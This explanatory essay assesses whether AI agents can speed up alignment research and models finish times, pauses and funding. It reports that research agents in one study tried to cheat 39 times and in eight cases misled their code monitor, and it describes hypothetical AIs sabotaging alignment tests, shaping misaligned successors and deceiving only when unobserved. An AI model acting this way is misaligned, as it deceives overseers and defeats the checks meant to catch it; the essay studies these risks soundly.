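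| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | Games that reward unethical choices |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

Before a team started, four agents built from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, surveyed the literature on the failure. The team's five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, ending early if their scores stopped improving. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result. A separate AI monitor checked the code and rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model or used benchmark data. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, sent it to a separate evaluator, and posted the score and code for the other agents to build on.

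A method's score on a benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes. For example, a method that raises a model from 60 to 80 percent closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which is 0 if the model fails to improve on any one benchmark. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores 0 overall, while an ordinary average would give 33 percent.

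Scores rose on all ten failures. For each one, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size, and the gains persisted. The methods also beat the untrained model on nearly every comparison under Petri, a tool that uses AI to invent new scenarios and grade the model's behaviour in them. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the results didn't generalise.

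An agent could also reduce a failure by damaging the model, since a model that can barely answer questions will rarely give deceptive answers. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but their samples were so small that this check caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the study's earlier version, reports in its appendix that instruction-following got worse for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

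### Agents against 28 researchers

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. These people had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

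Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The people had one attempt and never saw how their ideas performed, while the agents could revise theirs. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods were scored with random errors, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the capability check, so the agents needed only one valid method with a score above zero to win.

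Even so, the agents were cheap. Running five agents for 48 hours cost $960 in model fees, or about $4 an hour each, not counting the cost of the processors they trained on. One person working for eight hours costs $1,200 at the $150 an hour that the study paid its participants.

Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups performed about equally well, which is evidence against a product model for this kind of problem, at least for expert advice on what to try first. But people had already chosen the failures, picked and checked the benchmarks, and written most of the literature that every agent read. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods were variations on an approach that dominates that literature. The experiment did not test how the agents would do without this earlier human work.

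Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight of the 39, the agent misled the monitor about a banned plan. None of the methods reported in the study came from these attempts, but the researchers warn that an AI researcher more determined to get a high score might manipulate the evaluation itself.

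### One large gain or a compounding one

In these experiments, Claude models surveyed the literature and developed the methods. The models they repaired did no research, so improving them couldn't speed up the next round of work. The experiments show that AI can produce a gain on a measurable problem quickly and cheaply, but they could not show whether such gains compound.

In another part of the study, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data and raised the early version's Petri score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The best set had only about 2,400 examples.

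A weaker model can therefore do some of the work of aligning a stronger one. The gains would compound only if the newly aligned model could then align its own successor faster or better than it otherwise could have, and nobody tested this. Sonnet 5 worked directly towards the Petri score that the study reports, so the 65 percent result is less convincing than the held-out results for the small models.

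There is weak evidence that the agents benefit from accumulated knowledge. On sycophancy, they closed 23.3 percent of the gap when they could read each other's results and 17.1 percent when they couldn't. Removing the literature survey lowered the score from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. But each version of the experiment ran only once, and the two scores with nothing removed differ by six points, so these drops may be noise. Even if the effect is real, m could still be below 1.

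Chen and colleagues expect a "naturally slowing pace of recursive self-alignment". The agents could test many ideas because each took half an hour of training, so five agents sharing 150 trials equally would need 15 hours. But some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each trial took two days, the same 150 would take 60 days. Alignment would still progress, but perhaps more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Some failures may also have no benchmark, because they are new or were too rare in earlier models for anyone to build one.

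In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a loop in which each round does start from the previous round's result. They used automated attacks to find weaknesses in a model, trained it on them, and attacked the improved model again. The loop accepted a new version only if it was safer and still useful. Across four models, the average success rate of a kind of attack not used in training fell from 86 to 31 percent.

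The loop stopped finding improvements after one accepted round for one model, two rounds for two models and three for the last. According to the paper, only the target model changes between rounds. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, guided the search throughout, so making the target safer did not improve the search. The gains were large but came from a fixed method approaching its limit. Part of that limit may be due to the measure, since one model began with a 2 percent failure rate on the main set of attacks and had little room to improve. New kinds of attack might restart the loop.

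### Research without a score

Most alignment research has no leaderboard. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions that human researchers had just answered in papers not yet public. The first question, which is close to alignment, was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well developers can control them. The second was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resemble the data it started with.

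The agents, again built from Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model fees and a budget for computing. One of each original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's version as if for a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, the agent's version of the persona paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering and needed technical help only with a bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to hit a series of errors they couldn't solve. The agents also began with hypotheses much like the original authors' but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but committed to one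 method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

More resources would not have helped much, because both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer also repeatedly rejected their drafts, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with a better design.

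Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers, which might have led them to judge the papers more harshly. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same problems, though newer models may do better.

Opus 4.8 beat experienced researchers' ideas in one study and failed in the other, so the task probably explains the difference more than the model does. An agent with a score to improve can try 150 methods and keep the best, but on a task without a score it has to decide what would count as an answer and recognise when its approach is failing.

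More recent work also suggests that people are still needed to frame problems. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examines how people direct research agents that create benchmarks, and finds that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. People also did this work for Chen and colleagues before the agents started. If this work stays slow, a shortage of good benchmarks may limit how many alignment problems agents can take on.

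### A researcher's estimate, and its correction

These experiments don't measure how much faster a human researcher becomes with AI. For alignment, the available figures are mostly personal estimates. In the forum post *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a researcher describes work on parameter decomposition, which breaks a neural network into parts that people can understand. The team spent most of its time running many variants of a method on toy models, studying the results and running more. The researcher guessed that after 6 to 12 months of tool improvements, even without better AI models, agents could make this work three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier.

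Two months later, the author reduced the estimate for the team's current work to between 1.5 and 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Experiments that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, the results were harder to interpret, and more of the work was thinking about which variant made sense.

A threefold to fivefold speed-up saves 67 to 80 percent of the time a project takes, while a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times saves 33 to 50 percent. In two months, on the same research agenda, the estimated share of time that tools could save fell by almost half. These estimates are one person's judgement about tools that didn't exist yet, and they mainly show how risky it is to generalise from a few months of work. The drop does fit Chen and colleagues' worry that alignment research slows down as its experiments become more realistic.

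Waiting for people also causes delay. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. Removing all the waiting would make those sessions five times as fast. Some of the waiting is probably because people are away from their desks, but some is for human judgement, which alignment research can't easily give up.

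### Which field speeds up first

AI also speeds up capabilities research. The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will make most areas of capabilities research ten times as fast before it does the same for safety research.

The author rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 means AI can speed up the work most easily. Each final rating combines the author's judgement with ratings from three AI systems. The group averages below are calculated from the author's ratings.

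| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks are short | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Work is engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Plenty of data to train AI on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Labour, not computing power, is scarce | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Little risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Companies want to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
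| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Capabilities research leads mainly because its results are easier to check. Safety research's one large advantage is that it needs less computing power, so extra labour helps it more. With the author's weights, this advantage cancels almost all of the lead that capabilities research gets from easier checking. The overall result would reverse only if computing power had more than twice its current weight.

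That advantage could also shrink if alignment experiments come to need larger models and longer runs, as the parameter decomposition team found, because labour would then no longer be the scarce input. If safety scored no better than capabilities on that factor, the gap between their average scores would grow from 1.24 to about 2.3 points.

Scores vary a lot by area. Alignment theory has the lowest, at 4.04, because it depends on insight and its results are hard to check. Testing models for dangerous capabilities scores 5.93, higher than improving the algorithms for the first stage of training, at 5.37. Some safety work might therefore speed up before some capabilities work.

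The author spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. The weights and ratings are uncertain, and the scores can't be converted into years. If a new generation of AI speeds up every field almost at once, the order in which they speed up will hardly matter. The model also leaves out how well researchers can divide tasks, where people slow progress, and how researchers might move between fields. A commenter adds that the model assumes capabilities research needs little creativity, although inventions such as the transformer made many new abilities possible. The author agrees that the forecast becomes much less relevant if progress depends on another such invention.

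### Why alignment research can be hard to judge

Alignment research scores low on feedback even though many alignment researchers run experiments, as other scientists do. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith explains the low score by sorting research by how people judge it.

In "number-go-up" research, a clear metric either improves or doesn't. In normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, and they can settle disagreements with further experiments or mathematical proofs. In conceptual research, which includes most philosophy, people can only think and argue, and they never get to see the answer.

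Alignment research includes all three kinds of research. Reducing a model's rate of deception on a benchmark is number-go-up research, and studying how a network represents information is normal science. Deciding which dangers to prepare for, or whether the combined evidence shows that a system is safe, is at least partly conceptual work.

Carlsmith also distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. We usually have reason to believe that a colleague who wrote a paper was trying to get it right. We have less reason to believe this about an AI system, so its papers need closer scrutiny. Experts also disagree about which alignment research is good, so a goal such as "as good as the best human researchers" has no agreed meaning.

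Carlsmith doubts that splitting a hard judgement into parts, or having AI systems argue both sides, will always be enough. For example, a large group of people with no training in physics would struggle to judge a new string theory paper, even if each checked only a small part.

He is somewhat reassured by how common the problem is. Companies that want AI to design products, find cancer treatments or improve AI itself also have to judge work that has no simple score. They have strong financial reasons to find better ways to judge it, and until they do, the problem slows capabilities research too. People also have a good record of judging experimental science, which much of alignment research resembles. For AI to be useful, we only have to recognise work as good as top human experts produce, which should be much easier than judging work far better than theirs.

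But he thinks this reassurance has limits. Mistakes in other fields may do less harm. AI may also automate capabilities research well before biology or physics, which could leave alignment researchers little time once companies have learned to judge AI's work in those sciences. If AI systems have hidden goals, they might do honest work in biology and sabotage alignment research, so their record in other fields would be a poor guide. In a reply to a reader, he accepts that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate.

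Another reader objects that normal science depends on conceptual work more than Carlsmith allows. The reader gives the example of looking up how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemicals and finding very different numbers. Someone has to work out what each number measures before more data can help. The results of Kirgis and colleagues support this objection. Both of their questions were experimental, and the agents ran experiments without trouble but failed to see which ones would answer the questions.

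Those results also suggest that producing good research may be an earlier obstacle than judging it. The AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that the human experts did, but the agents couldn't produce anything better. However, the agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft, so it is unclear whether it would recognise good work.

Scores are not always reliable either. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish normal models from ones deliberately trained to be misaligned. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested. An agent could close most of the gap on every deception benchmark and still leave a model that deceives people only when it expects nobody to check.

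### How to tell a one-off gain from a compounding one

Researchers could test for compounding by giving teams of agents a series of alignment failures to fix and recording how long each fix takes. Some teams would keep everything they produced, including methods, tests and tools, while the others would start afresh each time. All the teams would use the same AI model, hardware and amount of human help, and would have to meet a fixed standard on held-out tests.

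Suppose a team that starts from scratch each time needs 40 hours for every failure. The table shows two ways a team that keeps its results might do better. In one, it builds useful tools on the first failure and then gains nothing more. In the other, each failure takes 20 percent less time than the one before.

| Failure | Starting afresh | One-off gain | Compounding gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
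| Second | 40 hours | 20 hours | 32 hours |
| Fourth | 40 hours | 20 hours | 20.5 hours |
| Seventh | 40 hours | 20 hours | 10.5 hours |

On the fourth failure, both teams are about twice as fast as the team that starts afresh. Even a careful single comparison of research with and without AI tools therefore can't distinguish the two cases. That requires a series of measurements, with different teams working on the failures in different orders. Otherwise, the times might shrink only because the later failures were easier.

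Keeping the AI model fixed isolates the effect of alignment research on itself. To measure how much alignment research gains from better AI, researchers could repeat the same alignment tasks, along with a set of capabilities tasks, using several generations of models. If a new generation halves the time for capabilities tasks but cuts the time for alignment tasks by only a tenth, the gap in speed between the two fields will widen with each such generation.

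Chen and colleagues' work on Opus 4.8 suggests another test. Three versions of the model could compete to align the next one: the version that Sonnet 5 aligned, the version that Anthropic released, and the early version that neither had finished training. If all three do equally well, better alignment isn't making the AI a better alignment researcher.

Compounding could also work against alignment. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which AI agents with bad goals influence the training of their successors and sabotage the tests that would reveal it, so that each generation is both more capable and misaligned. Any of these experiments should therefore include some models in which researchers have deliberately planted flaws. If the agents' methods miss more of these flaws in each generation, the time needed to fix a failure could be falling only because the agents are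 checking less well.

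## What each model implies for when alignment problems are solved

Nobody has yet run such experiments, so the feedback exponent for alignment research is unknown. We can still use the current pace of research and the amount of work remaining to calculate how much the exponent would matter, though the remaining work is much harder to estimate than the pace.

### How much of the work is done

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that researchers are about 10 percent of the way to solving alignment, or perhaps 20 percent if the laborious detail work doesn't count. The author starts from a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic with five levels of difficulty: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. (P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) To put numbers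 on this scale, the author asked AI models to estimate the person-years spent on each problem.

| Problem | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP, still unsolved | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI alignment and safety so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

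Steam safety reached 3,600 person-years of work around 1870. By then engineers knew roughly what to do, but 75 to 88 percent of the work remained. They had more or less finished by around 1900, at 27,000 person-years. Rocketry reached the same two totals in 1945 and about 1954, when its rockets flew about 200 miles and most informed people thought a Moon landing was decades or generations away. The author judges that alignment today is further along than rocketry was then, but not as far along as steam safety was.

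By this comparison, researchers may have done anywhere from 0.1 percent of the work, if alignment is as big as Apollo, to all of it, if alignment is as big as steam safety. The author narrows this to 10 or 20 percent by reviewing recent progress in the field, and admits that the result is a "gut feeling". The amount of work done so far is also uncertain, because Claude and ChatGPT gave ranges for it that barely overlapped.

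Person-years also measure effort, not results. Mathematicians have put about as much effort into P versus NP as engineers had put into steam safety by the 1870s, and they may be nowhere near an answer. If alignment depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, the percentage doesn't indicate when someone will have it. The author doubts that alignment depends on such an idea, because safety work in most fields consists of adding many layers of precaution.

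### Finish dates under each exponent

The estimate is good enough for an illustration. Suppose that alignment takes 100 units of work, that researchers have done 15, and that they now do 5 a year. Suppose also that research effort stays constant and that no step has a minimum duration. Defining a unit is a separate difficulty, and the pace of 5 is invented. The post assumes that the total work done grows by about 20 percent a year, which would be 3 units in the coming year. At that pace, every date below would take two thirds longer to reach.

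If progress is additive, the pace never changes. Researchers have 85 units left and do 5 a year, so they finish in 85 / 5 = 17 years.

With linear feedback, the pace is always the same fraction of the work already done. That fraction is 5/15, or one third, so after t years researchers have done 15 × e^(t/3) units. They finish when this equals 100:

e^(t/3) = 100/15 ≈ 6.67

t = 3 × ln 6.67 ≈ 3 × 1.90 ≈ 5.7 years

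The other rows of the table come from the general equation in the same way. The last two columns show what happens if the problem is twice as large.

| m | Years to finish 100 units | Years to finish 200 units | Extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 65 | 265 | 200 |
| 0 | 17 | 37 | 20 |
| ½ | 9.5 | 15.9 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| 1½ | 3.7 | 4.4 | 0.7 |

All five fields start at the same level and pace, but the first takes almost eighteen times as long as the last. After one year, researchers would have done about 19 units if m is −1 and 22 if m is 1½, and no existing measure of alignment progress could detect that difference.

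The fields differ most in how long the last 20 units take, which is eight months with linear feedback and 24 years if m is −1. The forum post predicts something closer to the second case, with a long period in which researchers know what to do but are still reducing the chance of failure. Work on steam safety and Apollo both ended that way. But much of that work was routine and employed many people, so AI might do much of the equivalent work in alignment.

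### Errors about size and errors about speed

Doubling the size of the problem from 100 units to 200 delays the additive field by 20 years and the linear-feedback field by about 2. The additive field does the second hundred units at the same pace as the first. The linear-feedback field is doing 33 units a year by the time it reaches 100, and it keeps getting faster. Its total doubles every 3 × ln 2 years, or about 2.1 years, so doubling the problem adds that much time whatever the original size.

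If researchers do 2.5 units a year instead of the assumed 5, every date in the table is twice as far away. That adds 17 years in the additive field, slightly less than doubling the size of the problem does. In the linear-feedback field it adds 5.7 years, nearly three times as much as doubling the size does. The problem would have to be 6.7 times as large to cause the same delay.

When gains compound, knowing how fast the field is growing is more useful than knowing how much of the work is done. Suppose the current pace is 5 units a year and, given the 10 to 20 percent estimate, we don't know whether researchers have done 10 units or 20. In the additive field, the remaining work takes 18 years if they have done 10 units and 16 if they have done 20. In the linear-feedback field, it takes 4.6 years if they have done 10 and 6.4 if they have done 20, because 5 units a year is 50 percent growth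 on a base of 10 but only 25 percent on a base of 20.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the length of task AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. If the measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings, the predicted dates would move by only about two years. Choosing which years to include had a larger effect: when METR fitted the trend to data from 2024 and 2025 alone, the predicted date for month-long tasks moved by about two and a half years.

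An additive field can behave the same way if its workforce is growing. The forum post cites growth of roughly 20 percent a year in the number of AI safety researchers. If the additive field starts at 5 units a year and its pace rises by 20 percent annually, it finishes in 7.7 years instead of 17, and doubling the problem adds 3.5 years instead of 20. Uncertainty about the size of the problem therefore matters less while the pace keeps compounding, whether because knowledge builds on itself or because more people join.

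### What an extra piece of work is worth

Suppose researchers in another field give alignment researchers a finished result worth one unit. In either model, the result saves the time they would have taken to produce it themselves, which is about 0.2 years, or ten weeks, at today's pace of 5 units a year.

Now suppose that the same result arrives when researchers have done 60 units. In the additive field, the pace is still 5 a year and the result still saves 0.2 years. In the linear-feedback field, researchers are doing 20 units a year by then, so it saves only 0.05 years, or less than three weeks. A result is worth four times as much today as it would be at level 60. (If m is −1, it is the other way round. Researchers at level 60 are down to 1.25 units a year, and the result saves almost ten months.)

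When gains compound, early results are worth more than later ones, but early effort is not worth more than later effort, as long as the cost of effort stays the same. For every m in the table, an extra week of the whole field's effort brings the finish forward by a week, no matter when it happens. Under linear feedback, for example, a week of research produces four times as many units at level 60 as it does today, but each unit saves a quarter as much time, so the two effects cancel.

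AI may change that. Suppose AI systems developed outside the field become available in a given year and from then on do alignment research nine times as fast as people, so the combined pace is ten times what it would have been.

| AI arrives | Additive field finishes | One unit today saves | Linear-feedback field finishes | One unit today saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Year 17 | 10 weeks | Year 5.7 | 10 weeks |
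| Year 6 | Year 7.1 | 1 week | Year 5.7 | 10 weeks |
| Year 2 | Year 3.5 | 1 week | Year 2.4 | 1 week |

As in Finnveden's example, early work in the additive field loses most of its value, here nine tenths, if AI arrives in year 6. Early work in the linear-feedback field keeps its full value because people have already finished by then.

The best time to spend a fixed budget depends on how much more it would buy later. Under linear feedback, a budget that buys one unit today has to buy more than four at level 60 for waiting to be better. Accumulated knowledge alone raises the amount it buys to four units, so any fall in the cost of research labour makes waiting better. In the additive field, the budget only has to buy more than one unit later, but knowledge doesn't increase what it buys, so any fall in labour costs again makes waiting better.

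Duplication, by contrast, favours doing the work earlier. If λ is one half and AI makes the workforce a hundred times as large, one more researcher adds only a tenth of what a researcher adds today. AI labour would then have to cost less than a tenth as much as human labour for waiting to be worthwhile. Work with a long minimum duration also has to start early, whatever the labour costs.

All this assumes that the date AI labour arrives doesn't depend on alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith describes an intermediate goal that would change this, an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), which is AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, so if people could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment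 MVP first and finish faster with its help.

Suppose that researchers can trust AI with the work once they have done 40 of the 100 units, and that the pace rises tenfold from that point. The additive field reaches level 40 in year 5 and finishes in year 6.2. A unit of work that helps reach level 40 still saves ten weeks, because it brings forward the date when AI can take over. A unit from the remaining 60 saves one week. On this view, early work loses most of its value unless it helps people use AI safely.

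The 60 remaining units also hardly affect the date. Doubling the size of the whole problem while keeping the first 40 units the same delays the additive field by two years instead of twenty. Carlsmith says the plan could still fail. An alignment MVP may not be enough to solve the rest of the problem, or a company may not give one enough time or computing power.

People can also waste early work by misjudging what will matter. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, calls this nearsightedness, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see which problems are important and which ones somebody else will solve anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later. In the linear-feedback field, a result is worth four times as much today as at level 60, so today's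 result needs at least a one in four chance of being relevant to be the better choice. With a one in ten chance, it would save about one week on average, while the later result would save more than two.

### When the target moves

The discussion so far has treated the problem as having a fixed size, but more capable AI may need better alignment methods. In Carlsmith's simple picture, AI development is safe as long as the most powerful system stays within the range that developers know how to make safe. Whether it does depends on two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI speeds up the development of even better AI. In the safety loop, better AI speeds up alignment research, risk evaluation, and cooperation between the people who have to manage the risks. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or help people restrain it. Carlsmith is most frightened by scenarios in which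 AI does huge amounts of capabilities research while safety still depends on slow and scarce humans.

Suppose that the level of safety required doubles every four months and the level achieved doubles every eight. Both start at 1.

| Month | Required | Achieved | Required ÷ achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 24 | 64 | 8 | 8 |

Over two years, alignment research improves eightfold, but the ratio of the level it needs to the level it has reached also grows eightfold, doubling every eight months. Even if methods today were four times as good as they need to be, they would lose that margin in 16 months.

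Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives four months as the recent doubling time for the length of task that AI models can reliably complete on their own. But nobody knows how the required level of safety depends on task length. If the required level rises in proportion to the square root of task length, it doubles every eight months, and alignment keeps up in this example. The eight-month figure for alignment is invented, because there is no agreed measure to base it on.

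If the target grows exponentially, alignment with any m below 1 eventually falls behind unless its workforce keeps growing, even though the same field would solve a problem of fixed size. Linear feedback (m = 1) isn't enough either if alignment grows more slowly than the target. The field that finished in 5.7 years doubles its level only every 25 months, so it would fall behind a target that doubles faster than that. With m at 1½, alignment does overtake the target in theory, but if both start level, it does so within a week of the date when its own level becomes infinite, long after the equation has stopped being believable.

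### What a pause would buy

In a June 2026 passage quoted by Scientific American, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier AI development so that alignment research and social structures can keep up. How long such a pause would need to last depends heavily on which model of research productivity is correct.

The first case is a problem of fixed size, with dangerous AI five years away. By then, the linear-feedback field has done 79 of its 100 units of work and would need an eight-month pause to finish. The additive field has done 40 and would need a 12-year pause. If the problem is twice as large, the pauses are 2.8 years and 32 years. Governments might conceivably agree to a pause of eight months, but it is hard to imagine them agreeing to one of 32 years.

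The same thing happens with the moving target. Suppose a pause begins after two years, when safety has risen from 1 to 8, and holds the required level at 64. If safety keeps doubling every eight months, it reaches 64 in two more years. But the rise from 1 to 8 could also have come from steady gains of 3.5 a year, and at that rate the remaining 56 would take 16 years.

Even the shorter estimate assumes that alignment research keeps its pace during the pause, but it will slow down if part of its speed comes from continual improvements in AI models. If its doubling time rises from eight months to 12, catching up takes three years. Instead of pausing, developers could halve the pace of capabilities research, so that the required level also doubles every eight months. The gap would then stop growing, provided that alignment research didn't slow down too.

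In these models, a pause of a given length has the same effect whenever it happens. Twelve months without new capabilities improve the ratio of achieved to required safety 2.8-fold, whether the pause happens now or just before the dangerous systems arrive. Timing matters only if some months are more productive than others.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects moderate progress on safety until AI systems with fully general abilities exist, then weeks or months of very rapid progress, because researchers could examine the real system and use it to help with the work. Progress would stay fast for about another year and become slow after a few more years. For many settings of his model, the best policy is to build such systems quickly and then pause briefly before deploying them widely. In some cases, it is worth speeding up beforehand to reach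 the productive period sooner.

His model weighs the risk from AI against the deaths that happen while people wait, since he expects a successful superintelligence to cure disease and ageing. It counts only the interests of people alive now. If remaining life expectancy is 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that everyone dies is below about 97 percent.

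Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. A simplified version of his model reproduces the pattern. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent, one person in 40 dies each year, and the aim is to maximise the chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch. If safety work removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, waiting isn't worthwhile. If it removes 10 percent, the best delay is about nine years. If it removes 90 percent, the best delay is only 20 months because the risk falls so quickly.

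The rule of launching early when progress is slow depends on counting only existing people. Bostrom notes that when future generations are included, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. His case for a late pause depends just as much on the burst of safety progress, which the model assumes and nobody has observed. The burst would also have to come when AI systems are most capable of deceiving the people who examine them, and developers in a race would have to stop at that point. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

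### Spending now or later

People who fund alignment research face a similar choice. If m gives them no reason to prefer early or late effort, their choice depends on the return on investments, the price of research labour and the chance that the money arrives too late.

Suppose a funder has $100 million and can earn 5 percent a year on it. After five years, the fund is worth $128 million. But if there is a 10 percent chance each year that dangerous AI arrives and makes further spending pointless, the money has only a 59 percent chance of still being useful by then. Its expected value is $75 million, so spending now is better. If AI also cuts the price of research labour to a tenth within those five years, the expected value rises to $750 million at today's prices, and waiting is much better. The decision depends far more on how much the funder expects AI to lower the price of research labour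 than on the interest rate, and that expectation is the hardest assumption to check.

Saving all the funding for a final burst also reduces the total amount of effective research. If λ is one half, spreading $100 million evenly over five years produces more than twice as much effective research as spending it all in one year.

Two models partly disagree about how fast funders should spend on AI safety. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tentatively conclude that funders should together spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimate that funders were then spending 3 percent or less. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate never exceeds 5 percent a year, even if advanced AI comes soon, though the author says the model is incorrect. The second model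 supports spending more than the 3 percent of 2022 only if the true rate is near the top of its range, so the case for faster spending rests mainly on the first model.

The kind of work funded may matter more than when it is funded. Besides discussing nearsightedness, Ord lists reasons for acting early that apply only to some kinds of work. Correcting a field's direction and acquiring skills are more useful the sooner they happen. An hour spent on recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of work later. In 2014 he therefore recommended building up people and resources over the following decade and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards. He made exceptions for research that shows whether a danger is real or that attracts other researchers to the subject.

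That advice suited a time when experts expected human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. The forum post considers a shorter schedule. At the present growth rate of 20 percent a year, in five years the field will have done about 2.5 times as much total work as it has now. If it is 10 percent finished today, it would then be 25 percent finished, and if it is 20 percent finished, it would reach 50 percent. With growth of 50 percent a year, the total would be four times as large, and those figures would be 40 and 80 percent. The author thinks the faster growth is feasible because training programmes have far more applicants than they can fund.

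These projections treat progress as proportional to total effort, which means that m is 0 and λ is 1. If they are extended on the same assumptions, the work is finished in 8.8 to 12.6 years at the current growth rate and in 5.7 to 7.5 years at the higher one. After two years, the faster-growing field has done only 8 percent more total work than the slower one, before subtracting the time experienced researchers spend training newcomers. After five years, it has done 59 percent more.
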